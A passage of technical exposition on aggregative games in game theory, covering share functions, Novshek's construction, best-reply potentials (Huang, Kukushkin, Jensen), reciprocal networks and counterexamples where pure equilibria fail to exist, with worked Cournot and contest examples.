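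In the three-firm game, each firm's share of the total X is 1/X − 1, which falls from 1 at X = 1/2 to 0 at X = 1. The three shares add up to 1 at X = 3/4, which is the equilibrium total. A backward reply can rise with the total even as its share of the total falls, so the method doesn't need best replies to be monotone.

Cornes and Hartley assume that each player chooses from an interval starting at 0, and that payoffs are continuous except possibly where everyone chooses 0. They call a player regular if three conditions hold:

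- Against any total of the others' strategies, the player's set of best replies is convex.
- At each positive total X, the player has at most one backward reply.
- For each share above 0 and up to 1, there is at most one total at which the player takes that share.

A regular player has a continuous share function that is strictly decreasing wherever it is positive. If all players are regular, the game has at most one equilibrium in which anyone chooses a positive amount. It has exactly one such equilibrium if some player has a positive best reply when the others choose 0, or if the shares add up to more than 1 as the total approaches 0. The licence game does not meet the first two conditions, because a firm whose rivals make 0.4 has two separate best replies, and a firm has two backward replies at every total from 0.5 to 0.7.

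Cournot firms are regular if their costs are continuous and convex and inverse demand satisfies p′(X) < 0 and 2p′(X) + X·p″(X) < 0. These conditions allow more kinds of demand than Novshek's condition, but they rule out the fixed costs that Novshek allows.

The method also works for the lottery contest with unequal valuations, which has no ordinal potential. If a player who values the prize at V_i spends a positive amount, the player's best reply satisfies V_i·s_i = X², where s_i is the other players' total spending. The player's share of the total is therefore 1 − X/V_i when X is below V_i, and 0 otherwise. In Ghosh and Goldberg's two-player contest, the valuations are in effect 1 and 10. The shares add up to 1 when (1 − X) + (1 − X/10) = 1, so X = 10/11 and the shares are 1/11 and 10/11.

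When a player joins, their share adds to the sum, so the sum reaches 1 at a higher total. If a second player with a valuation of 10 enters this contest, the total rises to 5 and the player with a valuation of 1 drops out. Cornes and Hartley prove that entry by an active player always raises the total when players are regular. Such entry makes the existing active players worse off if, as here, a higher total lowers their payoffs when their own strategies are fixed.

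### Why the conditions are nearly the weakest possible

Cornes and Hartley found that one player can meet a slightly weaker condition than regularity. That player's share function may have flat or vertical stretches, provided the player has a single best reply to every positive total of the others' strategies and at most one when the others choose 0. If two players have flat stretches, the sum of the share functions can equal 1 over a range of totals, all of which are then equilibrium totals.

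No weaker condition on individual players guarantees a unique equilibrium. Suppose a player's share is 0.4 at a total of 2 and 0.5 at a total of 3. An opponent whose share is 0.6 at a total of 2 and 0.5 at a total of 3 would make both totals equilibria. Such an opponent can be regular, because every continuous share function that starts at 1 and then strictly decreases until it reaches 0, or approaches it, is the share function of some regular player. That player's payoff can be minus the distance from (x_i, X) to the curve of desired replies.

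This argument applies whoever the opponents are, so the conditions can be relaxed when the players are related. If n players are identical, each has a share of 1/n in any symmetric equilibrium, so the share function only needs to behave well for shares of 1/n or less. With identical firms, convex costs and demand of constant elasticity, the general conditions give a unique equilibrium if the elasticity is above 1. Cornes and Hartley's result for identical firms requires only an elasticity above 1/n.

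### No path to the equilibrium

Novshek's argument and share functions don't explain how players would reach an equilibrium. Lowering the total is a step in a proof, and no player controls the total. When it is 0.7 in the licence game, firms 1 and 2 are each assigned 0.3, which is a best reply if a firm's rivals together make 0.4. But each firm's rivals are together assigned only 0.3, so the assigned outputs aren't best replies to each other.

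Best replies don't always lead to an equilibrium, even a unique one, as the cycles in Ghosh and Goldberg's contest show. Cornes and Hartley therefore study stability separately, using a model in which players adjust continuously towards their best replies. They prove that with smooth payoffs, and apart from borderline cases where a player is about to drop out, an equilibrium with m active players is locally stable if m·b_i′(X) < 1 for every player, meaning that players who start close enough to the equilibrium converge to it.

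## Building a potential from monotone best replies

Novshek's argument proves that an equilibrium exists when best replies fall as the others' total rises, but it gives no function that rises as players adjust their strategies. Such a function exists and depends on the payoffs only through the best replies, so it works in markets where neither matching derivatives nor the product formula gives a potential.

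### Replies without jumps

Suppose strategies start at 0, and each player has a single best reply r_i(s_i) that falls continuously and strictly as s_i rises. Then r_i has an inverse: r_i⁻¹(t) is the total of the others' strategies to which t is the best reply. In the three-firm game without a licence, a firm whose rivals make 0.4 does best to make 0.3, so r⁻¹(0.3) = 0.4. Let A_i(x_i) be the integral of r_i⁻¹(t) from t = 0 to t = x_i, and define

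P = A_1(x_1) + A_2(x_2) + … + A_n(x_n) − (the sum of x_i·x_j over all pairs).

The derivative of P in x_i is r_i⁻¹(x_i) − s_i. It is positive when x_i is below the best reply to s_i, because x_i is then the best reply to some larger total, and negative when x_i is above the best reply. With the others' strategies fixed, P is therefore maximized at r_i(s_i), which makes it a best-reply potential.

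In the three-firm game, r(s) = (1 − s)/2, so r⁻¹(t) = 1 − 2t and A_i(x_i) = x_i − x_i². P is then the exact potential obtained earlier by matching derivatives.

The construction also handles curved demand with unequal costs, where both of the direct methods fail. Let the price be 1 − X² and let firm i have constant unit cost c_i. Its marginal profit is 1 − c_i − X² − 2x_i·X. Setting this to zero, writing X as x_i + s_i and solving for s_i gives

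r_i⁻¹(x_i) = √(1 − c_i + x_i²) − 2x_i,

which falls as x_i rises. If the three unit costs are 0.09, 0.23 and 0.23, the outputs 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 form an equilibrium. For firm 1 the formula gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is what its rivals make, and for each of the others it gives 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

When best replies rise with the others' total, both signs change. P becomes the sum of the pair products minus the sum of the A_i, and its derivative in x_i is s_i − r_i⁻¹(x_i), which is again positive below the best reply and negative above it. Suppose three partners in a joint project choose efforts between 0 and 1, and partner i's payoff is x_i(1 + s_i) − 2x_i². The best reply is (1 + s_i)/4, its inverse is 4t − 1, and

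P = (the sum of x_i − 2x_i² over all partners) + (the sum of x_i·x_j over all pairs).

Its maximum is at an effort of 1/2 each, which is the equilibrium.

### One pair term for every player

The others' strategies enter P only through the sum of the products x_i·x_j. For every player i, the terms of this sum that contain x_i add up to x_i·s_i, so the derivative of the sum in x_i is s_i, the only number to which player i responds. The proof needs aggregation for this step.

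The construction fails when influence runs only one way, as in the game where Ann wants to differ from Bob, Bob from Carol, and Carol from Ann. To make Ann respond to Bob, P would need the term −x_A·x_B, where x_A and x_B are Ann's and Bob's strategies. But that term also makes Bob respond to Ann, whom he ignores. No further term can remove Bob's response and keep Ann's, because the derivative of P in x_A and then x_B is the same as the derivative in x_B and then x_A. If each of the three responds to the sum of the other two, influence runs both ways and the pair products give every player the right response.

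Even when each player responds only to the sum of the others' actions, the signs of their interaction terms must agree for a single P to work for everyone. The pursuer and the evader each respond to such a sum, since each has only one opponent. But the pursuer needs the term +x_1·x_2 in P and the evader needs −x_1·x_2, so no single P works for both.

### Replies that jump

With a licence fee, a firm's best reply jumps from 0.3 to 0, and no output between 0 and 0.3 is a best reply to any total. The inverse r⁻¹ is undefined there, so the definition of A_i needs to change.

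Draw a graph with the others' total s on the horizontal axis and player i's best reply on the vertical axis. The integral of r_i⁻¹ from 0 to x_i is the area under the best-reply curve and below the height x_i, measured in horizontal strips. The same area measured in vertical strips is

A_i(x_i) = the integral of min{x_i, r_i(s)} from s = 0 to s = M_i,

where M_i is the largest total the others can choose. This formula doesn't use an inverse, so it applies to any decreasing best reply, with or without jumps. At a total to which the player has several best replies, r_i(s) can be any of them. If all best replies are decreasing, there are at most countably many such totals, and they don't affect the integral.

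For increasing replies the corresponding function is the sum of the pair products minus, for each player, the integral of max{x_i − r_i(s), 0}.

The proof that P rises is from Kukushkin (2005), with the sign of the total reversed to suit decreasing replies. It assumes that strategy sets are compact, that best replies exist and have a closed graph, and that no best reply to a larger total exceeds any best reply to a smaller one.

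Suppose player i faces the total s_i and moves from x_i, which isn't a best reply to s_i, to y, which is. Suppose also that x_i is a best reply to some other total s*. The move changes the part of P that depends on player i's strategy from A_i(x_i) − x_i·s_i to A_i(y) − y·s_i.

Since y is a best reply to s_i, the curve r_i is at least y at totals below s_i and at most y at totals above it. The area A_i(y) therefore consists of a rectangle, y·s_i, and the area under r_i from s_i to M_i. The rectangle cancels with −y·s_i. In the same way, A_i(x_i) is x_i·s* plus the area under r_i from s* to M_i. Subtracting gives

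P(new) − P(old) = the integral of r_i(s) − x_i from s = s_i to s = s*.

If s* is larger than s_i, then r_i(s) is at least x_i at every total between them, so the integral can't be negative. As s falls towards s_i, r_i(s) approaches a best reply to s_i, because the graph is closed, and x_i isn't a best reply to s_i. So r_i(s) is strictly above x_i at totals just above s_i, and the integral is positive. If s* is smaller than s_i, then r_i(s) is at most x_i between them and strictly below it near s_i. The integral is again positive, because it now runs from right to left, which reverses its sign.

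On the graph, the rise in P is the area between the best-reply curve and a horizontal line at the old strategy. In the licence game, a firm that makes 0.5, as it would if it were alone, has a best reply of 0.4 when its rivals make 0.2. The area between the curve and the line at 0.5, from s = 0 to s = 0.2, is a triangle of size 0.01. Switching to 0.4 also raises the firm's profit before the fee by 0.01, from 0.15 to 0.16.

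### Strategies inside a jump

The proof assumed that the old strategy x_i was a best reply to some total. If it isn't, P may fail to rise.

In the licence game, A is 0.4x for outputs up to 0.3, because a firm wants to make at least 0.3 whenever its rivals make less than 0.4. If the rivals make exactly 0.4, the part of P that depends on the firm's output is 0.4x − 0.4x = 0 for every output from 0 to 0.3. All these outputs maximise P, but only 0 and 0.3 are best replies. For instance, at the profile (0.4, 0.2, 0), no firm can raise P by changing only its own output. But the price is 0.4, so the second firm takes in 0.08, pays 0.09 for the licence and would do better to shut down.

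Strategies above or below all of a player's best replies can cause the same trouble. A_i is flat above player i's largest best reply, so if the others all choose 0, P doesn't fall when player i chooses a larger strategy.

Kukushkin deals with this by first comparing the sets of players whose strategies are best replies to some total. A profile ranks higher than another if its set includes everyone in the other's set and at least one more player. If the two sets are the same, the profile with the higher P ranks higher.

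One can get the same effect by adding a bonus to P of one point, or any other positive amount, for each player whose strategy is a best reply to some total. The slope of A_i at a given strategy is the length of the range of totals at which the player wants more than that strategy. This length is at least s_i at strategies below the best reply y and at most s_i at strategies above it, so y maximizes A_i(x_i) − x_i·s_i, and moving to y never lowers P itself. A player who moves to y from a strategy that is never a best reply therefore gains the bonus without lowering P itself. A player who moves from a strategy that is sometimes a best reply keeps the bonus and raises P.

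P with the bonus is thus a best-reply potential. Because the best replies have closed graphs, a limit of strategies that are best replies to some choice of the other players is also such a strategy, so the bonus is upper semicontinuous. Since P is continuous, P with the bonus has a maximum. Every player is playing a best reply at this maximum, so a pure Nash equilibrium exists.

### The licence game again

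In the licence game, A(x) = x − x² − 0.09 for outputs from 0.3 to the cap of 0.5. The construction never uses the fee of 0.09 explicitly, but the fee appears in A(x) because the area under the best-reply curve is missing the part that the fee removed.

A therefore agrees with the firm's own part of the exact potential at 0 and from 0.3 to 0.5. Between 0 and 0.3, the exact potential drops by 0.09 as soon as the firm produces anything and then climbs back, whereas A follows a straight line across the dip. With the others' outputs fixed, P has no dips, although profits do. P can still have several separate peaks when all the outputs vary together. Like the exact potential, it is 0.16 at (1/2, 0, 0) and about 0.153 at (1/3, 1/3, 0).

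If the price is 1 − X² and there is a licence fee, neither direct potential exists. Suppose production is free and the fee is 49/384. The inverse formula with c_i = 0 gives the best positive output, and a firm covers the fee only if that output is at least 7/24, that is, if its rivals make at most 11/24. As the rivals' total rises from 0 to 11/24, the best reply falls from about 0.577 to 7/24, and then it drops to 0. All the assumptions of the proof hold, so P with the bonus is a best-reply potential.

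Without the bonus, P is about 0.198 when one firm produces 0.577 and about 0.193 when two firms produce 0.354 each. Both are equilibria, and the first maximizes P. If three firms were active, each would produce 0.258, but each would rather leave because the other two would produce a total of 0.516.

The size of a change in P no longer matches the gain in profit. A firm that enters an empty market and produces 0.577 earns about 0.257 after the fee, while P rises by only 0.198. P depends only on best replies, so any two games with the same best replies have the same P, however large their payoffs. As with an ordinal potential, a profile that nearly maximises P can therefore leave some player with a large regret.

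### From Huang's thesis to an existence theorem

Kukushkin (2015), in *Cournot tâtonnement in aggregative games with monotone best responses*, traces the function to Z. Huang's 2002 doctoral thesis at Stony Brook University. Huang studied fictitious play in games with a continuum of strategies. In fictitious play, each player best-replies to the average of the others' past actions.

Dubey, Haimanko and Zapechelnyuk (2002), in *Strategic Substitutes and Potential Games*, modified Huang's function and showed that it is a pseudo-potential for games with aggregation and strategic substitutes or complements, which implies that these games have pure equilibria. In the version published in 2006, they noted that strategy sets needn't be convex, so the existence result covers Cournot markets in which firms can't divide their output into arbitrarily small amounts. They also found that several adjustment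 processes converge to equilibrium.

Suppose each of the three firms owns one plant, which either produces 0.4 or stands idle. The price is 1 − X and there are no costs. A firm's rivals can produce 0, 0.4 or 0.8 in total. Running the plant earns 0.24, 0.08 or −0.08 respectively, so a firm runs its plant unless both rivals run theirs. Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply, because each firm can produce only 0 or 0.4.

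The integral in A runs over all totals from 0 to 0.8, including those that can't occur, so r must be defined at those totals too. Dubey and colleagues joined the known values of the best reply with straight lines, while Kukushkin gave each impossible total the best reply to the nearest possible one. In this example both methods give A(0.4) = 0.24. P is 0 with no plants running, 0.24 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.24 with three, so it is highest at the equilibria, where two plants run.

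The integral equals a weighted sum over the totals that can occur, where each total's weight is half the combined length of the gaps next to it. In the example, the weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 for totals of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Real choices therefore don't depend on totals that cannot occur, though Kukushkin anticipated that a fastidious reader might dislike the proof because they seem to. The exact value of A(0.4) doesn't matter either. If it were 0.4·c, starting a plant would change P by 0.4·(c − s), which has the right sign for any c between 0.4 and 0.8.

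Kukushkin also wrote that both this function and Novshek's construction were tricks "defying any explanation". The picture of areas seems to remove some of the mystery. Kukushkin had already used Novshek's construction in 2004 to show that best replies can't cycle in finite games with sums. But Huang's function covers many more games, so Kukushkin judged it clearly better.

The same argument covers both complements and substitutes, which is unusual. Tarski's theorem had long established that equilibria exist under complements, so in that case the new result is mainly about the potential. Under substitutes, the potential gives both existence and an account of how players might reach an equilibrium.

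### When players are indifferent

The proof above requires every best reply to fall as the others' total rises, but often only some do. For example, a firm that is indifferent between several outputs over a range of totals may have one best reply that falls and others that don't.

Suppose the price in the three-firm game without a licence stops at zero instead of turning negative. If two firms produce 1/2 each, the price is zero whatever the third firm does, so every output is a best reply for the third firm. If the other two produce slightly less in total, its best reply is close to 0. An output of 1/2 is therefore a best reply to a total of 1 but not to a total of 0.9, which violates the assumption that all best replies fall as the other firms' total output rises.

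The rule r(s) = (1 − s)/2 is still a decreasing selection, and it gives the same P as before. When the rivals produce 1 in total, every output is a best reply, but only 0 maximises P. P is therefore a pseudo-potential but not a best-reply potential. The equilibrium in which each firm produces 1/4 still maximises P, but the one in which all three firms flood the market does not.

In general, suppose payoffs are continuous, strategy sets are compact, and each player has a best-reply selection that never rises as the others' total increases. Including the selection's left and right limits at each jump gives a set of replies that has a closed graph and still never rises. These limits are best replies because payoffs are continuous. When P with the bonus is built from this smaller set, all its maximisers in x_i are best replies, so it is a pseudo-potential and an equilibrium exists.

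If all best replies fall, P is a best-reply potential and no sequence of moves to best replies can return to where it started. A selection alone doesn't guarantee this, as an example from Kukushkin shows. Three players choose whole numbers and respond to the sum of the other two:

- Player 1 chooses from 0 to 4. The best reply is 4 if the others' total is 0, and 0 if it is 6. For totals from 1 to 5, the strategies 1, 2 and 3 are equally good and better than the rest.
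- Player 2 chooses from 0 to 5. The best reply is 5 if the total is at most 2, and 0 otherwise.
- Player 3 chooses 0 or 1. The best reply is 1 if the total is at most 4, and 0 otherwise.

Every move in the following sequence takes one player from a strategy that isn't a best reply to one that is:

(0, 5, 1) → (0, 5, 0) → (3, 5, 0) → (3, 0, 0) → (4, 0, 0) → (4, 0, 1) → (1, 0, 1) → (1, 5, 1) → (0, 5, 1).

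The sequence can return to its starting point because player 1 chooses 3 against a total of 5 and 1 against a total of 1. This reply rises with the total, even though every payoff is consistent with substitutes. If player 1 always chose 2 when indifferent, the second move would lead to (2, 5, 0), which is an equilibrium.

Kukushkin showed in 2004 that ties of this sort can't produce a cycle in finite games with sums and complements. He knew of no setting in which best replies behave better with substitutes than with complements, and of no reason why they should.

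The problem does not arise if, whenever a higher strategy is at least as good as a lower one against some total, it is strictly better against every smaller total. All best replies then fall as the total rises. Novshek's demand condition ensures that payoffs have this property while the price is above zero, because a firm's marginal revenue then strictly falls as its rivals produce more. Novshek's markets therefore have best-reply potentials, apart from possible ties once the price has reached zero.

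### Replies without a closed graph

If payoffs jump as the others' strategies change, best replies may not have a closed graph. Kukushkin gives a two-player game in which each player chooses a number between 0 and 2, and each player's best reply increases with the other's choice. The best reply to z is z/2 + 1/2 if z is below 1, and z/2 + 1 otherwise. The only equilibrium is (2, 2).

If both players start below 1 and take turns to best-reply, their choices approach (1, 1) and P rises at every step. But (1, 1) isn't an equilibrium, because the best reply to 1 is 3/2. When one player makes that move, P stays at 1/2. The value of the best reply at a single total doesn't affect an integral, so when the other player chooses 1, P is the same at 1, the limit of the best replies to numbers just below 1, as at 3/2, the best reply to 1. After that move, best replies lead towards (2, 2), where P is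 1.

To restore a potential, Kukushkin adds a third stage to the ranking, which applies only when the first two are tied. It places a true best reply above a strategy that is only a limit of best replies to nearby totals. Most of the proof shows that this third stage never cycles. The result is a ranking of profiles instead of a single number, but it is enough to show that an equilibrium exists when strategy sets are compact and best replies exist and are monotone.

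Since the theorem no longer requires best replies to have a closed graph, it also applies to players who follow fixed rules for breaking ties. A firm in the licence game might stay out of the market whenever entering would only break even. Its reply is then 0 when its rivals produce 0.4, but close to 0.3 when they produce slightly less. Kukushkin's theorem implies that, whatever monotone rule each player adopts, there is an equilibrium in which every player follows their own rule.

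## Which aggregates allow the construction

The area argument uses the plain sum in only one place, where the pair products give every player the right term at the same time. Another aggregate works if some function can replace the pair products. Jensen (2010), in *Aggregative games and best-reply potentials*, gives conditions under which such a function exists.

Let x_−i stand for the strategies of everyone except player i. A game is quasi-aggregative in Jensen's sense if it has the following continuous functions:

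- An interaction function σ_i for each player, which turns x_−i into a single number. Player i's payoff depends only on that number and on x_i.
- An aggregator g, which assigns a number to each profile x.
- A shift function F_i for each player, which recovers g from that player's own strategy and the interaction function, so that g(x) = F_i(σ_i(x_−i), x_i).

Players may have different interaction and shift functions, but g must be the same for all of them. In the three-firm market, σ_i is s_i, the rivals' total.

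A more general form of the definition adds a term that player i can't affect:

g(x) = F_i(σ_i(x_−i), x_i) + v_i(x_−i).

The sum of pairwise products has this form. For firm 1, x_1·x_2 + x_1·x_3 + x_2·x_3 = s_1·x_1 + x_2·x_3, where s_1 = x_2 + x_3, so F_1 is s_1·x_1 and v_1 is x_2·x_3.

Jensen assumes that each player has a best-reply selection r_i(σ_i) that never rises as σ_i rises, and that each F_i has strictly increasing differences. The second assumption means that for any two strategies y > z of player i, F_i(σ, y) − F_i(σ, z) strictly increases with σ.

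The total X fails the second assumption because, with g = X, F_i is s_i + x_i and the difference is y − z whatever the rivals do. But X²/2 summarizes the total just as well, and with g = X²/2 the difference contains the term s_i·(y − z), which grows with s_i.

Suppose also that strategy sets are compact and best replies have closed graphs. Jensen's theorem is that the game then has a pseudo-potential P, so that

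every x_i that maximises P(x_i, x_−i) is a best reply to σ_i(x_−i).

P has a maximum, so a pure Nash equilibrium exists even if payoffs aren't quasi-concave and strategy sets aren't convex. The theorem also covers best replies that rise with an aggregate, because they fall with the negative of that aggregate, provided a suitable g exists after the change of sign.

### The integral with a shift function

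Let D_i(σ, x_i) be the derivative of F_i in σ, and suppose it is continuous and strictly increasing in x_i, which is the smooth version of Jensen's second assumption. Let m_i and M_i be the smallest and largest values of σ_i. The potential is

P = A_1(x_1) + … + A_n(x_n) − g(x), where

A_i(x_i) = F_i(m_i, x_i) + the integral of min{D_i(σ, x_i), D_i(σ, r_i(σ))} from σ = m_i to σ = M_i.

For the pair products, F_i is s_i·x_i, so D_i is x_i and F_i(0, x_i) is zero. This leaves the integral of min{x_i, r_i(s)}, as before.

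To see why P works in general, fix the others' strategies and let s be the resulting value of σ_i. The part of P that depends on x_i is A_i(x_i) − F_i(s, x_i). Since F_i(s, x_i) equals F_i(m_i, x_i) plus the integral of D_i(σ, x_i) from m_i to s, the terms F_i(m_i, x_i) cancel. What remains is

- minus the integral of max{D_i(σ, x_i) − D_i(σ, r_i(σ)), 0} from m_i to s, plus
- the integral of min{D_i(σ, x_i), D_i(σ, r_i(σ))} from s to M_i.

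The first integral penalises choosing more than the best reply to some smaller σ, and is zero if x_i is at most r_i(σ) for every σ below s. The second integral is as large as possible if x_i is at least r_i(σ) for every σ above s. Since r_i never rises, x_i = r_i(s) meets both conditions and maximises the sum.

The strictness of D_i matters because if D_i were the same at two strategies, the integrals could not distinguish them, and P might not rise when a player moved from one to the other. P still needs the bonus for strategies that are best replies to something, because a strategy inside a jump at s also meets both conditions.

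### Generalised means

A generalised mean of positive strategies is the average of their q-th powers, raised to the power 1/q. Setting q = 1 gives the ordinary average. Larger values of q give more weight to the largest strategies, and as q approaches 0 the generalised mean approaches the geometric mean.

For positive q, let σ_i be the sum of x_j^q over the other players and let

g = (x_1^q + … + x_n^q)²/2.

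Then F_i is (σ_i + x_i^q)²/2 and D_i is σ_i + x_i^q, which strictly increases with x_i. All of Jensen's conditions on the aggregate hold.

Suppose the three Cournot firms are wheat farms with square fields, and each farm chooses its side length x_i. Output is x_i² and the price is 1 minus the sum of the squares. A farm's best reply is the square root of (1 − σ_i)/2, and at the equilibrium each side is 1/2, which gives the familiar output of 1/4. The integral now compares x_i² with r_i(σ)², since g depends on the squares.

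The same change of variables works for negative q if strategies stay away from zero, and taking logarithms works for the geometric mean. More generally, the construction works for any aggregate that is an increasing function of h_1(x_1) + … + h_n(x_n), where each h_i is continuous and strictly increasing. We can then treat each player as choosing h_i(x_i) instead of x_i, and these new choices add up.

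### Reciprocal networks

Some aggregates are not sums in disguise. Kukushkin gave the example in 2005 of owners of small parking lots who decide how much lighting to install. Lamps cost money but lower the owner's insurance costs, and some of their light reaches other lots. Player i's aggregate is

σ_i = the sum of α_ij·x_j over the other players,

where α_ij is the share of lot j's light that reaches lot i. If α_ij depends mainly on the distance between the lots, it equals α_ji. Kukushkin calls such influence reciprocal.

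The aggregator is the sum of α_ij·x_i·x_j over all pairs, and F_i is σ_i·x_i. The terms for light between two other lots go into v_i, which is why the network needs the more general form. D_i is x_i, so the integral is the same as for a plain sum. If each additional unit of light lowers insurance costs by less than the one before, owners install less light when they receive more from their neighbours, whatever the shape of their lighting costs, and an equilibrium exists.

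Take three lots in a row, where half of a lot's light reaches the lot next door and none reaches the lot beyond. Suppose each owner wants a total light level of exactly 1, so that the best reply is 1 − σ_i. Then

P = (the sum of x_i − x_i²/2 over the three lots) − x_1·x_2/2 − x_2·x_3/2.

It is largest at (1, 0, 1), where the owners at the ends install one unit each and the middle owner installs nothing because half a unit arrives from each side.

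The players in this network do not share a total, since each receives a different amount of light. Novshek's argument works by lowering a common total, so it does not apply.

Influence can differ between the two directions, as long as rescaling the aggregates makes it symmetric. Suppose lot 1 has taller masts, so its lamps send each neighbour twice as much light as the neighbour's lamps send back. Multiplying σ_1 by 2 restores the symmetry and doesn't change the order in which owner 1 ranks the others' choices. In general, positive weights w_i with w_i·α_ij = w_j·α_ji for every pair are enough. With three players who all influence one another, such weights exist if the products α_12·α_23·α_31 and α_13·α_32·α_21 are equal and α_ij always has the same sign as α_ji.

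Ewerhart proved a related necessary condition for a smooth game to have an ordinal potential. At any interior equilibrium where no cross-derivative is zero, there must be positive weights w_i such that w_i·∂²u_i/∂x_i∂x_j = w_j·∂²u_j/∂x_j∂x_i for every pair of players i and j. The weights can differ between equilibria.

Kukushkin's theorem also allows products of several players' strategies, provided that each product has the same coefficient for every player in it. With three players, σ_1 could be −x_2 − x_3 + 2x_2·x_3, with matching formulas for the others. Raising x_2 then lowers σ_1 when x_3 is below 1/2 and raises it when x_3 is above 1/2, so whether player 1 treats player 2's strategy as a substitute or a complement depends on player 3. Kukushkin offered no specific economic model with such aggregates but thought they would have uses.

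### Mean and variance

Jensen's own example of a new situation is a payoff that depends on the player's strategy and on a linear combination of the mean and variance of all strategies. Let V be the variance, the average of x_j² minus a². The part of V that involves x_i is

((n − 1)·x_i² − 2x_i·s_i)/n².

The others' strategies enter this part only through s_i. So if player i's payoff is a function of x_i and a, plus a constant times V, the best reply depends only on s_i, and the pair products again serve as g.

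Suppose each of the three Cournot firms, with no licence fee, receives a bonus of 9V on top of its profit. Leaving out terms the firm can't affect, its payoff is x_i − 3x_i·s_i + x_i². This is convex in x_i, so the best reply is always at one end of the range: 1/2 if the rivals' total output is below 1/2, and 0 if it is above. Kakutani's theorem therefore doesn't apply, but the best reply falls as the rivals' output rises, and equilibria exist, including (1/2, 0, 0) and (1/2, 1/2, 0).

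The construction depends on how the variance enters the payoff. If the variance affected the price, it would be multiplied by the firm's own output, and the best reply would depend on both s_i and the sum of the rivals' squared outputs. A single σ_i can't generally represent both.

One combination does work however it enters the payoff. Let m be the mean and V_i the variance of the strategies of the players other than i. With three players, the product x_2·x_3 equals m² − V_1, and with n players the sum of such products over all pairs of others is

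(n − 1)·((n − 2)·m² − V_i)/2.

This aggregate is a polynomial of Kukushkin's reciprocal kind, with the sum of all triple products as g. Player i's payoff can therefore be any function of x_i and the aggregate, as long as best replies are monotone in the aggregate.

### Mixing complements and substitutes

In a reciprocal network α_ij can be positive for some pairs and negative for others. Suppose firm A makes a component that firms B and C both use, while B and C compete with each other. A's output is a complement to theirs, and theirs are substitutes. Let the best replies be (x_B + x_C)/2 for A, (1 + x_A − x_C)/2 for B and (1 + x_A − x_B)/2 for C. Then

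P = x_B + x_C − x_A² − x_B² − x_C² + x_A·x_B + x_A·x_C − x_B·x_C,

which is largest at the equilibrium, where each firm chooses 1/2. Each pair of firms agrees on the sign of its product, so one function serves all three.

If A's output is measured in reverse, all three pairs become substitutes. Kukushkin noted that reversing and rescaling strategies can turn any three-player network with reciprocal, nonzero links into a game where each player responds to the plain sum of the others' strategies. The strategies are then all complements if the number of negative links is even, and all substitutes if it is odd. In the even case, Tarski's theorem already gives an equilibrium. The component market has one negative link, so it falls in the substitutes case, where existence is harder to prove.

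With a plain sum, each player gives every other player's action the same weight, so no P of this kind works for both a player whose replies rise and one whose replies fall. The product of their actions would have to enter P with both a positive and a negative sign, as in the chase between the pursuer and the evader. Ewerhart cites quantity competition between one dominant firm and several small ones as a well-known market where some replies rise and others fall. Such a market can still have an equilibrium, for instance if payoffs are quasi-concave, even where Ewerhart's condition on slopes rules out an ordinal potential.

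### Where existence fails

A two-player game always has a suitable aggregate, since σ_i can be the other player's strategy and g can be x_1·x_2. The only remaining condition is that the best replies are monotone, and a single violation can leave the game with no equilibrium.

Suppose both players choose numbers from 0 to 1. Player 1's best reply is 1 − x_2. Player 2's best reply is (1 − x_1)/2 when x_1 is below 1/2 and 1 − x_1/2 when it is above, with a tie at 1/2. Each reply decreases as the other player's number increases, except that player 2's jumps from 1/4 up to 3/4 at the tie. Player 1 is at a best reply only if the two numbers add up to 1. When player 2 is at a best reply, they add up to either (1 + x_1)/2, which is at most 3/4, or 1 + x_1/2, which is at least 5/4. The game therefore has no pure-strategy equilibrium, and continuous payoffs can produce these replies.

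Reciprocity is just as hard to drop. In a three-player game from Kukushkin's 2005 paper, all best replies are decreasing and only one link is missing. Player 1 chooses 0 or 1, player 2 chooses 0 or 2, and player 3 chooses 0 or 3.

- Player 1 looks at x_2 + x_3 and chooses 0 if it is at least 3.
- Player 2 looks only at x_1 and chooses 0 if it is 1.
- Player 3 looks at x_1 + x_2 and chooses 0 if it is at least 2.

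Otherwise each chooses the positive number. The sum that player 1 sees reaches 3 exactly when player 3 is active, and the sum that player 3 sees reaches 2 exactly when player 2 is active. Player 1 does the opposite of player 3, player 3 does the opposite of player 2, and player 2 does the opposite of player 1. This is the game of Ann, Bob and Carol again, so there is no equilibrium.

Suppose player 2 also responds to player 3's strategy, choosing 0 if x_1 + x_3 is at least 1. Then each player responds to the unweighted sum of the other two players' strategies, and (0, 0, 3) is an equilibrium.

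Kukushkin showed that an equilibrium still exists despite one-way influence if the players can be ranked so that nobody influences a player of higher rank and influence between players of equal rank is reciprocal. Players may influence those of lower rank in any way. The top group has an equilibrium among themselves. Once their strategies are fixed, these act as constants for the next group, which then has an equilibrium too, and so on down the ranks. The game with the missing link has no such ranking, because player 3 influences player 1, who influences player 2, who influences player 3.

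### The maximum and the minimum

If neighbours benefit only from the brightest lamp in the street, player i's aggregate is the maximum of the other players' strategies. In 2015 Kukushkin wrote that "apparently" no g and F_i of Jensen's kind exist for this aggregate. Four strategy profiles are enough to prove this for three players.

Suppose such functions exist, and that players can choose 0, 1 or 2. Fix x_3 = 1 and compare the change in g when x_1 goes from 1 to 2 for x_2 = 0 and for x_2 = 1. The maximum of x_2 and x_3 is 1 in both cases, so player 1's formula for g gives the same change, F_1(1, 2) − F_1(1, 1). But raising x_1 from 1 to 2 raises player 2's aggregate from 1 to 2, and F_2 has strictly increasing differences, so player 2's formula gives a strictly larger change when x_2 = 1, which is a contradiction.

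Kukushkin proved in 2003 that games with monotone best replies to the maximum or the minimum still have a potential of another kind, an ordering of profiles. This also holds when each player responds only to their neighbours, as long as the neighbour relation is symmetric.

In finite games with falling replies, best replies can't cycle. Suppose they did, and let h be the highest strategy that anyone plays during the cycle. If some player stayed at h throughout, all the others would always face a maximum of h. Each of them would then move at most once, so there would be no cycle.

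So some player moves to h and later leaves it. While that player is at h, everyone else faces a maximum of h. Each strategy the others abandon was a best reply to a lower maximum, so they can only move down. When the player next revises, the maximum of the others is therefore no higher than it was when the player chose h. Since best replies fall as that maximum rises, the new best reply is at least h. It can't exceed h, the highest strategy in the cycle, so h is still a best reply and the player has no reason to leave.

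### Sums of vectors

A sum can also be a vector. In an example from Kukushkin's 2015 paper, each of three players chooses either (0, 0, 0) or a unit vector, which is (1, 0, 0) for player 1, (0, 1, 0) for player 2 and (0, 0, 1) for player 3. Each player sees only the sum of the other two players' vectors. One vector is larger than another if it is at least as large in every coordinate and larger in at least one.

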